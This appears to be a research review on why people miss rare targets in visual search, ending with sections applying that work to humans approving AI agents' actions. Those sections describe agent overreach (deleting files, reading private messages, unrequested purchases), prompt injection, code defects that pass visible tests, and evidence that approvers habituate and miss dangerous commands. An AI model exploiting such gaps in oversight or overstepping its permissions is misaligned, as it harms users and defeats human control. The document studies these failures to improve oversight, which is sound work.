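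Some radiologists may become more reluctant to report anything. In early studies with X-ray film, an added lump reduced correct reports of other abnormalities but not false alarms. In later studies with digital images, it reduced both, which suggests a stricter criterion for reporting. Nobody knows why the results changed.

### How researchers can overestimate second-target misses

Many studies compared how often people found a target when it appeared alone with how often they found it after finding another target. This comparison is biased because keeping only the displays in which people found target B first excludes those in which they found target A first, all of which were successes for A. The miss rate for A in the remaining displays will be too high even if neither target affects the other.

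Becker, Anderson and Brascamp published a correction in 2020. Let h be the share of two-target displays in which people find A, and let s be the share in which A comes second, out of the displays where they find both. If the two targets have no effect on each other, the hit rate for A after people have found B should be:

expected hit rate = h × s / (h × s + 1 − h)

Suppose people find A in 70% of these displays, and they find A second in half of the displays where they find both. The formula gives 0.35 / 0.65, or 54%. A researcher who compared this with the 70% for A alone would report a loss of 16 percentage points that finding B did not cause.

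Adamo and colleagues applied four methods to the same data to see how much this matters. The effect was 0.93 standard deviations with the method that Fleck and colleagues used in 2010, which also counted displays where people found the hard target first. It rose to 1.63 when they counted only displays where people found the easy target first. It fell to 1.50 when they compared matched displays and to 0.95 when they used the formula. The effect is therefore real, but some studies have exaggerated it.

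### Misses due to chance and misses due to the target

A person may miss a target by chance, or because something about the target or the display makes them miss it every time. To find out which, researchers show people each display twice, mixed in among many others. If misses are due to chance, the probability of missing the same target both times is the first miss rate multiplied by the second, so a miss rate of 30% each time would give 9%. If the target or display always causes the miss, people who miss it once will miss it again, and the probability of missing it both times will be 30%.

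*In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024) used this method with 34 people who looked for a T among Ls. People missed 22% of the Ts that stood apart from other letters and 31% of those in a tight cluster. In both cases, the rate of double misses was closer to what chance predicts, averaging 0.20 for the separate Ts and 0.30 for the clustered ones on a scale from 0 (all chance) to 1 (no chance). An earlier study by members of the same team found that chance explained less when the letters were on a mottled background, and that faint targets were responsible.

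*Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* (Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe, 2026) extended the method to displays with two targets. Twenty-two people searched displays of 24 letters for Ts while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. When there were two Ts, one always had high contrast with the background, and the other had either high or low contrast. People made a miss on both occasions in 4.8% of the displays with two high-contrast Ts, about what chance predicts. With one high-contrast and one low-contrast T, the figure was 17.8%, well above chance.

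The excess could have come from the display as a whole, for example from a confusing arrangement of letters, or from one of the targets. If the display were to blame, people might miss one T the first time and the other T the second time. The researchers therefore checked which T people missed on each occasion in the displays with mixed contrast:

| | Observed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
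| Missed the same T both times | 12.8% | 6.8% |
| Missed a different T each time | 4.9% | 4.0% |

Nearly all of the excess came from people missing the same T twice, especially the low-contrast one. Hulleman and colleagues conclude that the target itself was responsible, not the display around it. Even so, chance alone would have produced more than half of the double misses.

These results make it harder to attribute every missed second target to the first. A person who finds a dark T and misses a faint one might have missed the faint one anyway, so a comparison with the same target on its own is essential. Rarity may also have contributed to the result. Every display with two Ts had at least one high-contrast T, so the low-contrast Ts were probably rarer as well as fainter.

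In *Errors in Visual Search*, Li, Wolfe and Hulleman put yellow squares around all the letters in some displays, which showed where the letters were but not which one was the target, a T. The squares reduced misses only for the faintest Ts. Eye tracking showed that with the squares, people's gaze landed closer to the letters, and they were less likely to pass over a faint T without looking at it. When people still missed a faint T, they had usually looked at it briefly and moved on.

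## Ways to raise detection of the rare kinds

The yellow squares helped only with the faintest targets, and many other attempts to reduce misses of rare targets have done no better. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists several. Some researchers used an eye tracker to show people which parts of a display they had not yet looked at, but people searched no more thoroughly and missed rare targets as often as before. Presenting each display in two halves, one after the other, didn't help either. Filming people as they searched improved detection overall, but they still missed more targets when targets were rare.

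Many experiments tested only a single kind of target that was rare overall, so a remedy that worked in them may not suit a search for several kinds. Some remedies also just make people more willing to answer "present", which raises false alarms along with hits.

### Dividing the list or changing the question

The simplest way to avoid the dual-target cost is to give each searcher only one kind of target. Menneer and colleagues tried this with rare targets. Hadjipanayi and colleagues report that searchers who divided the kinds between them missed significantly fewer targets than searchers who each looked for every kind.

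Each image then needs one search for every kind on the list. With two kinds of different colours, this may take no extra time, since people in an earlier experiment took longer over one combined search than over two single ones. But false alarms add up, so if two specialists each independently reject 5% of harmless bags, they reject 9.75% between them. Dividing the list stops the kinds from competing for attention, but the specialist in the rare kind becomes subject to the ordinary low-prevalence effect, because few bags contain a target of that kind.

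In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* (2022), Taylor and colleagues removed the "absent" answer by asking people to pick the object most similar to the target on every trial, whether or not the target was there. They ran three experiments, with 41, 40 and 44 adults. People showed a strong low-prevalence effect under ordinary instructions, but the researchers could not detect the effect when people picked the most similar object. People needed no training to use this strategy.

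The drawback is that people pick something on every trial, so a screener who worked this way would send every bag for a hand search. Gillies and Kosovicheva therefore had people decide, as a second step, whether the object they had picked was a target. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, the low-prevalence effect returned in that second decision. People can apparently pick out a rare target as the best candidate and still reject it, much as people in the eye-tracking experiments looked at rare targets and dismissed them.

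The instruction is also ambiguous when there are several kinds of target. One object in a bag may look most like a knife and another most like a bomb, so people would have to pick one object for each kind or decide which resemblance matters more. Taylor and colleagues saw the variety of prohibited items as an obstacle to using the method at airports.

Rich and colleagues (2008) varied how often each of four types of target appeared and asked people which of the four was there, without the option of answering "absent". In this task, the rare types were at no disadvantage. Nakashima and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, studied radiologists and novices looking for several kinds of lesion in medical images. They also found no effect of rarity when people had to name the kind of target they had found.

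These results are hard to reconcile with those of the students who watched for green bars and upright bars. The students had a separate key for each kind and still missed more of whichever kind was rare. The difficulty of the search may explain part of the difference, because Rich and colleagues used a simple search. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, note that slips in responding can explain why people miss rare targets in simple searches but not in harder ones. Offering people several answers can prevent such slips, but it doesn't help a person who has not seen the target.

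### Bursts of frequent targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tried seven remedies in their 2007 paper. According to Peltier and Becker, these included having two people search together, making people answer more slowly, adding common targets, mixing kinds of target that appeared at different frequencies, putting several targets in one display, and inserting periods when targets were frequent. Peltier and Becker report that only the last of these helped people find more rare targets.

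Chen and Howe give a slightly more favourable account of adding common targets. They say people found a rare tool more often when another tool appeared frequently. But when the rare target was a gun, which appeared on 1% of trials, adding a water bottle on 44% of trials did not reduce misses of the gun. The two accounts disagree about tools, but neither gives much reason to expect that adding common targets will help people find a rare kind that looks nothing like them.

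In the experiment that worked, people first practised on 300 simulated bags, half of which contained a target. They then searched 1,000 bags without feedback, and only 2% of these contained a target. Ten bursts of 40 extra bags interrupted this search. Half the bags in each burst contained a target, and people learned after every answer whether they were right. Their miss rate was no higher in the ordinary bags than in the bursts, but they raised more false alarms, so d' stayed about the same. The bursts also took a lot of time, since they made up 400 of the 1,400 bags.

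People in this experiment searched for guns and knives, and each kind made up half of the targets in the bursts. The researchers used different pictures in the bursts and in the ordinary trials, so people could not succeed just by memorising pictures. However, guns and knives were both rare in the ordinary trials and both common in the bursts, so the experiment can't show what would have happened to a third kind that the bursts left out.

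Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) also used a burst in the experiment mentioned earlier, with 125 newly trained US airport screeners. They made weapons common only in the fourth of five sets of bags. Scientific American reports that the improvement in that set carried over to the fifth, when weapons were rare again. Because the fifth set came last, practice may have contributed.

Chen and Howe report that the screeners became more willing to reject bags and better at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones. Evans and colleagues found the same with cytologists, who examine cells under a microscope, screening for cervical cancer. These gains in sensitivity are more convincing than most, because the known flaw in d', the measure of sensitivity, would have lowered it as people became more willing to say "present".

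Chen and Howe add that the effect of a burst wears off over a few dozen trials. An airport would therefore have to repeat the bursts throughout a shift, and screeners can't check real luggage during a burst.

### Artificial threats and probe trials

Threat image projection avoids that interruption by scattering artificial targets among the real bags. A screener who spots one learns immediately that it was artificial. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

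*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research in which detection improved at airports that had adopted the system, compared with airports that had not. Screeners also said the system made their job more engaging. But airports that adopt such a system may differ from the others in many ways. The performance data are also classified, so outsiders can't easily tell whether screeners got better at finding rare kinds or only at finding the kinds they saw most often in the artificial images.

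The paper's own four experiments tested the idea under controlled conditions. In the first, 102 students looked for a T among Ls. They did 250 ordinary trials without feedback, and 10% of these contained a T. The researchers added 50 trials with feedback. Some students got these in a single burst, with a T in half of them. Others got them as probe trials, which always contained a T and were scattered among the ordinary ones. After each answer to a probe, a red circle marked the T for three seconds. Both methods raised the hit rate on ordinary trials, and neither was reliably better. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. Students took slightly longer to answer "absent", about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8.

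The second experiment is the most informative for searches with several kinds of target. The researchers analysed results from 160 students who looked for a T or an O among Ls and Qs. In 150 ordinary trials, each target appeared 15 times. The researchers then added 50 probes and varied how many contained each target. The table shows how much the hit rate on ordinary trials rose, as a multiple of the standard deviation of that rise across students.

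| Probes containing this target | Share of all trials containing it, probes included | Gain in hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5% | −0.16 (not reliable) |
| 10 | 12.5% | 0.25 |
| 25 | 20% | 0.70 |
| 40 | 27.5% | 0.60 |
| 50 | 32.5% | 0.82 |

Students got no better at finding a target that never appeared in the probes, even though they searched for slightly longer. The probes had made that target rarer for them, reducing it from 10% to 7.5% of trials and from half to less than a fifth of all targets. In the same way, a seeded test that uses only guns could leave screeners no better at finding explosives.

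In the third experiment, the researchers tracked the eyes of 32 students as they searched larger displays. Four-fifths of the probes contained one of the targets and a fifth contained the other. The overall hit rate rose from 68% to 76%. On displays without a target, students tended to look first at the letters that resembled the more frequently probed target, a preference that lasted about twelve fixations. They also became less likely to miss that target by never looking at it, but they were about as likely as before to look at a target and dismiss it.

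Probes therefore seem to work mainly by guiding people's eyes, which may limit their value. In Godwin and colleagues' eye-tracking experiments, people looked at rare targets as quickly as at common ones and then failed to recognise them. Better guidance would do little to prevent those misses.

The fourth experiment, with 81 students, tested whether the feedback mattered. Again, one target appeared in four-fifths of the probes. The hit rate for that target, averaged over students with and without feedback, rose from 71% to 79%. The hit rate for the other target rose only from 67% to 70%, which was not a reliable change. Students without feedback improved only on the frequently probed target, while those with feedback also improved slightly on the other one, perhaps because the red circle showed them targets they would otherwise have missed.

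These are the most direct tests of a remedy for particular kinds of target, but they used letters, and both targets were equally rare in the ordinary trials. The method would also require many probes for a long list of targets. Ten probes for every 150 ordinary trials produced the smallest reliable gain. At that rate, covering all 78 prohibited items in the phone game Airport Scanner would take 780 probes for every 150 ordinary bags. The researchers suggest that probes mixing guns, knives and bombs might prepare people for weapons in general, but nobody has shown this.

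### Training people to recognise harmless objects

Screeners can't practise on every possible bomb, but they see clothes, chargers and toiletries all day. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training*, Muhl-Richardson, Parker and colleagues (2021) tested whether learning to recognise harmless objects would help people notice anything else in the bag.

In the first of four experiments, 60 novices sorted 196 X-ray pictures of single objects into categories, with feedback. One group saw only prohibited items, another saw only harmless ones, and a third saw an equal number of each. Everyone then judged 168 bags, each containing six objects and shown for five seconds. Half of the bags held a prohibited item that nobody had seen in training. These items came from 14 categories. Seven, including grenades and power tools, each appeared in about 2% of bags, and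 the other seven each appeared in 3% to 7%.

| Training | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited items only | 74% | 38% | 1.00 |
| Harmless items only | 62% | 15% | 1.46 |
| Both | 70% | 19% | 1.45 |

People who trained only on harmless objects were better at distinguishing bags with and without prohibited items than people who trained on the prohibited items, but they missed more of those items. Their advantage came mostly from raising fewer false alarms. Training on both kinds of object kept nearly all of that advantage without reliably increasing misses, so it is the better choice where a miss is worse than an unnecessary hand search.

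Neither method closed the gap between rare and common categories. Across the three groups, the odds of finding an item were about 1.8 times as high for common categories as for rare ones. The best-fitting model had the same gap for every kind of training. This is disappointing because someone looking for anything unfamiliar should have little reason to favour common threats over rare ones.

The instructions may also have contributed to the differences between the groups. The researchers told the group trained on prohibited items to treat unfamiliar objects as safe, and the group trained on harmless items to treat unfamiliar objects as dangerous. Some harmless objects also appeared in both training and test, but Muhl-Richardson and colleagues checked and found no evidence that this repetition accounted for the benefit.

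In a later experiment, 16 people trained on harmless and prohibited objects over two days, and another 16 spent the same time practising on whole bags. The first group found 81% of prohibited items in ordinary bags, compared with 74% for the second, with similar false alarm rates. In bags where objects overlapped heavily, they found 44% and 41%. Rare categories remained harder to find in the ordinary bags.

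### Rewards and other incentives

The criterion calculation with unequal costs suggests that people should find more of a rare kind if finding it earns them more. Hadjipanayi and colleagues tested this with the household objects described earlier.

They first measured the effect of reward alone. Three targets appeared equally often, and people who gave a correct answer within a second earned one, two or seven points towards a lottery, depending on the target. The odds of missing the one-point target were about 1.5 times the odds of missing the two-point target. The difference between the two-point and seven-point targets was smaller. The paper reports this smaller difference as highly reliable (p < .001), but the test statistic it gives (z = −1.09) is far too small for that p-value.

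Taken at face value, the two steps mean that a sevenfold difference in reward changed the odds of a miss by a factor of about 1.9. A sevenfold difference in frequency had a much larger effect in the timed search with equal rewards.

The researchers then made rarer targets worth more points, keeping the same 70/20/10 split. The rarest target was worth seven points, the middle one two points and the most common one a single point, so people could earn as many points from the rarest target as from the most common one over the whole session. If people had cared only about expected points, they should have found both equally often. But the odds of missing the rarest target were still about four times the odds of missing the most common one, compared with about seven times when every target was worth two points.

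The higher reward seems to have reduced the effect of rarity by a useful amount, but this comes from comparing two experiments with different people, and the researchers planned the comparison only after seeing the results. The ratio could also have fallen partly because people put less effort into finding the common target, which was now worth only one point. Hadjipanayi and colleagues recommend testing both schemes in a single experiment. They doubt that airports and hospitals could afford permanent bonuses and suggest using them during training instead, because other studies have found that rewarded targets keep attracting attention after the rewards stop.

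Earlier studies disagree about whether changing the rewards and penalties helps people find rare targets. Navalpakkam and colleagues asked people to find a single kind of line and took away more points for a miss than for a false alarm. People then found rare targets as reliably as common ones. Won and Leber, and separately Clark and Gilchrist, found that rewards did not overcome rarity. Wolfe and colleagues had people collect many targets from each display and made the rarer targets more valuable. People preferred the valuable targets however rare they were. Wolfe's participants could take as long as they liked, whereas Hadjipanayi's had one second.

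A bonus for overall accuracy is less likely to help. Muhl-Richardson and colleagues paid 25 people a fixed £8 for judging bags and another 25 between £6 and £10, depending on how many bags they judged correctly. The two groups had almost the same sensitivity (d' of 0.98 and 1.03) and the same criterion. The bonus gave people no extra reason to look for rare threats, because spotting a grenade earned no more than spotting a pair of scissors.

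Researchers have also tried to motivate people by means other than money. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, had 60 people with no medical training look for cancers in breast X-rays, 4% of which contained one. After each block, the researchers told some of them, falsely, that they were missing about 40% of cancers while most people missed 20%. These people then missed fewer cancers than people who got no feedback, but they raised more false alarms, and their d' did not change reliably. In a second experiment, people given false feedback about both kinds of error raised more false alarms but did not miss fewer cancers.

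Kunar and colleagues had more success with honest methods. Signing a pledge to do their best helped people find rare letters, but not cancers. People missed fewer cancers when the medical importance of the task was explained to them. Each of these experiments had one broad kind of target, so they don't show whether a motivated person would spend the extra effort on the rare kinds or the common ones.

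### Second answers and second readers

Letting people correct an answer is easy to do, and it removed the low-prevalence effect in the experiment by Fleck and Mitroff. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that in harder searches people still often missed rare targets, whether they could correct their answers or had to confirm them. The drivers' hazard experiment in an earlier section had a similar result. Correction helps only if people realise that they have made a mistake, and someone who did not recognise a bomb will not realise it. It should help least when the rare kind appears among common ones, because people then seldom answer "absent" out of habit.

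Papers disagree about double reading, in which two people check the same image, even when they describe the same experiment. According to Chen and Howe, the 2007 paper by Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues showed that a second searcher tends to miss the same targets as the first. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* also counts that result as a failure of double reading, but Kunar and colleagues count it as a success. In a later experiment by Kunar's team, which simulated breast screening, pairs missed significantly fewer targets than people working alone.

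How much a second reader helps depends on whether the two readers make the same mistakes. Suppose each reader misses 40% of a rare kind of target. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 16%. If some bombs are so unfamiliar that nobody recognises them, both readers will miss the same ones, and the figure could stay near 40%. Two people who check the same stream of cases also learn that the same kinds are rare, so their misses of those kinds are likely to overlap.

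Chen and Howe tested whether the second reader's time would be better used on artificial targets. In one condition, two people independently searched each image for a T on a noisy background, and a third person settled any disagreement. Ts appeared on 4% of the images. In the other, one person did the first search of each image, and the researchers used the time saved to add catch trials, which always contained a T and came with feedback. These raised the prevalence of Ts to 44%. People knew about the catch trials and why they were there, because radiologists would have to know too.

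The catch trials probably raised both the hit rate (odds of about 9 to 1 in favour) and false alarms (6 to 1), but the evidence for better sensitivity was weak. In a second experiment, the targets were blurred discs that looked more like tumours. The hit rate again probably rose, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity did not improve. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial. Only 14 people did the first searches in each experiment, and they looked for a single kind of target. But the results suggest why the probe experiments with letters added almost no false alarms. People who look straight at an L seldom mistake it for a T, but they can easily mistake a harmless smudge for a tumour.

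### Which remedies have the best evidence

The ranking below is for detecting rare kinds of target in a search for several kinds. For a single rare target, bursts would come first. The ranking includes the checklist that Nartker and colleagues tested with specific objects and broad categories.

| Rank | Remedy | Evidence for rare kinds among several | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probe trials that include the rare kind | Three experiments with two kinds; gains mainly for the kinds that people saw often in probes | Many extra trials |
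| 2 | Bursts of frequent targets with feedback | Worked with guns and knives, and with screeners looking for three kinds of weapon | Interrupted work, more false alarms |
| 3 | A checklist that names each target | Misses fell markedly when broad categories were the rarer kind | Much slower searches |
| 4 | Higher rewards for rarer kinds | Reduced the effect with three kinds, in an unplanned comparison | Money |
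| 5 | Dividing the kinds between searchers | Fewer misses when targets were rare | More searchers, and false alarms that add up |
| 6 | A separate answer for each kind | Worked in a simple search and with medical images, but not in continuous monitoring | A more complicated response |
| 7 | Training on harmless objects | Better sensitivity with 14 kinds, but rare kinds stayed at a disadvantage | Training time |

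Probe trials rank above bursts because researchers varied each kind's share of the probes and found that detection of a kind rose with its share. The burst experiments made all the kinds common at once, so they show that people can find several rare kinds after a burst, but they don't show that each kind has to appear in the burst. The evidence from professionals is stronger for bursts. The checklist might rank higher if a study separated the effect of naming each target from the effect of the extra time.

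The table omits similarity search, corrected answers, catch trials and double reading because the experiments described here on those methods did not compare a rare kind with a common one. Double reading is the most plausible of the four, provided the two readers don't neglect the same kinds. Giving the second reader only the rare kinds on the list could help avoid this. That would combine double reading with divided search, a combination that neither Menneer's team nor Kunar's reported testing.

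## What is known about people approving AI agents' actions

When an AI agent in the middle of a task proposes to run a command, send a file or buy a ticket, a person presses "allow" or "refuse". "Allow" is nearly always the right answer, but the person has to watch for many kinds of harm, some probably much rarer than others. The job looks simpler than a baggage screener's because the requests come one at a time, with no cluttered picture to search.

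### More than twenty kinds of harm

A good list of what an approver might need to catch comes from Anthropic, the company behind Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Anthropic wrote the list for a machine. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second AI model checks the agent's actions in place of a person, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes more than twenty default rules for what it should block. They fall into four groups:

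| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Destroying or leaking data | Mass-deleting cloud storage, overwriting a project's history, sending internal data outside the company |
| Weakening security | Turning off logging, installing a key that allows later access, changing the agent's own permissions |
| Trusting outside sources | Running code copied from elsewhere, scanning for usable passwords, sending data to a service the user never named |
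| Bypassing review or affecting others | Releasing changes straight to a live system, altering jobs the agent didn't create |

A person who approves actions by hand has to watch for the same harms, usually without a list of them. An agent may cause these harms by overstepping while trying to help, misjudging how much a command will affect, following instructions that an attacker has hidden in a file or web page (known as prompt injection), or pursuing a goal of its own.

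There seem to be no published figures for how often each kind of harm occurs in real requests. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 types of breakdown between people and agents. But the databases contain only publicly reported cases, so they can't be used to work out how common each type is.

A request can also hide the harm an action would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming people's files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

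Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Whether the practitioners approved an action depended on its scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where the agent was running.

### One dangerous command per session

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had earlier reported 93%. Most requests are probably harmless, so these rates don't prove that people are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't approve everything, although they may often reject a plan just to ask for a different one.

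To measure misses directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They did coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

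Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused the command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The check worked equally well at any point in the session.

Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused 6 that the check allowed. The remaining numbers follow from these:

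| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed. If their mistakes had been independent of the check's, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, not 6. Testers therefore helped least where the check failed, much like a second screener who overlooks the same bombs as the first. Blocking every command that either the check or the tester rejected would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

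The study can't show whether the fall from 17% to 5% is a low-prevalence effect. After 50 harmless requests, testers are more tired and more used to pressing "allow", and they have more reason to expect the next request to be harmless. These changes happen together, and with only one dangerous command per session, their effects can't be separated. The early and late figures also come from different testers, because no one saw more than one dangerous command.

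The fall explains only a small part of the misses, whatever caused it. About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on, before a long session could have tired them or taught them that danger was rare. By comparison, observers in the first baggage experiments missed 30% of targets at 1% prevalence. Testers may have already had a habit of approving from other work, may not have understood the command, or may not have cared what happened in an environment that wasn't theirs.

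Anthropic doesn't break down its published results by kind of harm, so it is unclear whether testers missed leaks more often than deletions. It also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless requests, so their sensitivity and criterion are unknown. The company published the study while making the automated check its default, so it had an interest in how the comparison came out. People guarding their own files might do better than paid testers. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

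### Results for different types of action

Other experiments do compare types of action. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent proposed 18 actions, 11 of which were required by the assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

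One group of 34 people decided on all 18 actions. For another group of 44, an AI model had already allowed eight harmless actions and passed on the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones. They approved these shares of the overreaching actions:

| Overreaching action | People who decided on all 18 actions | People who decided on 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% |
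| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% |

In the first group, approval rates were nearly the same for spending money, deleting a file and reading private data. People approved the airport call more often, probably because many saw it as helpful. The public post had the lowest approval rate, but with 34 people, the gap between 21% and 35% is only five decisions.

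The first group also allowed 94% of the required actions. If overreach counts as the target, these people had a d' of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.66. So they could tell overreach from required actions fairly well, but leaned towards allowing both. At this prevalence, the criterion formula from the section on recognition puts the error-minimising value of c at only about 0.25. (These figures pool people and actions, so they are rough.)

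An approval could reflect a preference instead of a failure to notice. Yan has some evidence on this from a third group of 35 people, who first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence. Most chose "ask", so they still had to make the decisions during the day. Before starting, they also judged some example actions. Overreaching actions that the same person had said the agent should never take came up 56 times, and people approved 24 of them. Something other than their stated preferences must have swayed them in those cases.

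Some harms can't be recognized from the approval request alone. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name is unremarkable, so an approver who sees only the request has no reason to refuse.

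In their experiment, 80 volunteers made 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests. Four groups of 20 saw different amounts of information:

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% |
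| The same facts, with the combined consequence in a sentence | 24% | 86% |

Many of the mistakes made by people who saw only a short description came from missing facts rather than inattention. It is uncertain whether the consequence sentence prevented more unsafe approvals than the log did. After adjustment, the sentence could plausibly have led to anywhere from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals than the log to 4 points more.

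Hossain and colleagues also separated harms visible in the request, such as a forbidden recipient, from harms that depend on earlier steps. People using the log approved 10 of 40 requests with a visible harm (25%) and 29 of 80 requests whose harm depended on earlier steps (36%). With the consequence sentence, they approved 7 of 40 (17.5%) and 22 of 80 (27.5%). When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, they approved 7 of 30 with either the log or the consequence sentence. Harms that depended on earlier steps were twice as common as visible ones, yet people missed them at a higher rate. The numbers are small, but they suggest that how hard a harm is to spot can matter more than how common it is.

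### Defects that pass the visible tests

Reviewing an agent's finished work differs from approving an action in advance, but it calls for similar judgments. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic tests in two, and passed the tests but had a silent defect in the other two.

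People readily noticed visible failures. They fixed silent defects in only 28 of 71 tasks, with success ranging from 8% to 75% depending on the task. When they failed to fix a defect, they still rated their confidence at four or five out of five 79% of the time. Programming skill helped, but experience with AI agents did not.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, people checked the code beyond the compulsory tests, but often only by rerunning an example or asking the agent to look again. In 35 tasks, their checks produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant, much as people in visual search sometimes look straight at a target and dismiss it.

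A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The benefit of a burst of frequent targets wears off in a similar way. However, the 1 of 11 figure comes from only six people.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that some treat passing tests as a guarantee that code is correct. People who work this way can easily catch a defect that makes a test fail, but will tend to miss one that doesn't.

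In everyday web tasks, people also miss small errors with large effects. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 people use an agent that displayed its steps as it worked. Among attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical problems, the result was wrong in 1 of 9 for ordering a pizza, 5 of 10 for collecting recipes, and 10 of 12 for working out the saving from annual aquarium passes.

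The team then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they felt more confident that the agent was right. People often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's approach was reasonable.

Detection was lower still when an attacker had taken control of the agent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people ordinary tasks to do with an agent, such as choosing between job applicants, and built an attack into each of nine scenarios. Only 8.6% of people noticed that something was wrong, and 2.7% identified the attack. Li and colleagues think that when people hand over a task, they shift from asking whether it is safe to asking whether it is done. Nobody had asked these people to look for attacks, so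 they were more like radiologists who overlook a gorilla in a scan than screeners who have a list of prohibited items.

### The missing experiment

No known experiment has varied how often different kinds of agent harm appear. Yan's participants all supervised the same seven overreaching actions, and Hossain and colleagues kept the proportions of visible and hidden harms the same for each interface. Studies like these can show that people miss one kind of harm more than another, but not whether they would miss it less if it were more common.

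Yan's first two groups come closest to a test of this, although the comparison concerns the overall prevalence of overreach. Overreaching actions made up 39% of the requests seen by people who decided on everything, and 70% of those seen by people who got only what the model passed on. If the low-prevalence effect applied, the second group should have missed a smaller share of the overreaching actions. They approved 46% of them, compared with 40% in the first group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Ten requests may be too few to learn how common overreach is, especially without feedback, and some people in the second group may have been less careful because a model had already checked the requests.

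Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, used field data to follow 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) from AI agents. Across 11,429 reviews, approval rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of people's reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their comments fell by 22%. Approval of code written by humans did not rise over the same months.

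Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation but can't rule out that the agents' code improved. If it did, reviewers were right to approve more of it. Defects would also have become rarer while reviewers were getting used to approving, as in Anthropic's study.

Some papers use assumptions where data on approvers are missing. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) compares policies on when an agent should ask for approval, using simulated approvers who become more likely to approve after every prompt. The best policy depends on the assumed rate of fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) also models reviewer fatigue without measuring it in real reviewers.

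### How far visual search is a guide

Like screeners, approvers watch for many kinds of target, some of them very rare, and seldom learn what they missed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies signal detection theory to people who oversee AI systems. It describes them as gathering evidence of a problem until they have enough to step in. If that description is right, the criterion formula should apply to approvers as well as screeners.

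Some causes of misses probably apply more than others when people approve AI agents' actions. Someone reading a one-line request has little to search, so failures to look in the right place should matter less than they do with luggage, and failures to recognise a target should matter more. The older experiments on single coloured shapes, which involved no search, may therefore be a better guide to simple requests than the X-ray studies. People do have to search when a command is long or when judging its harm requires checking a log of earlier steps.

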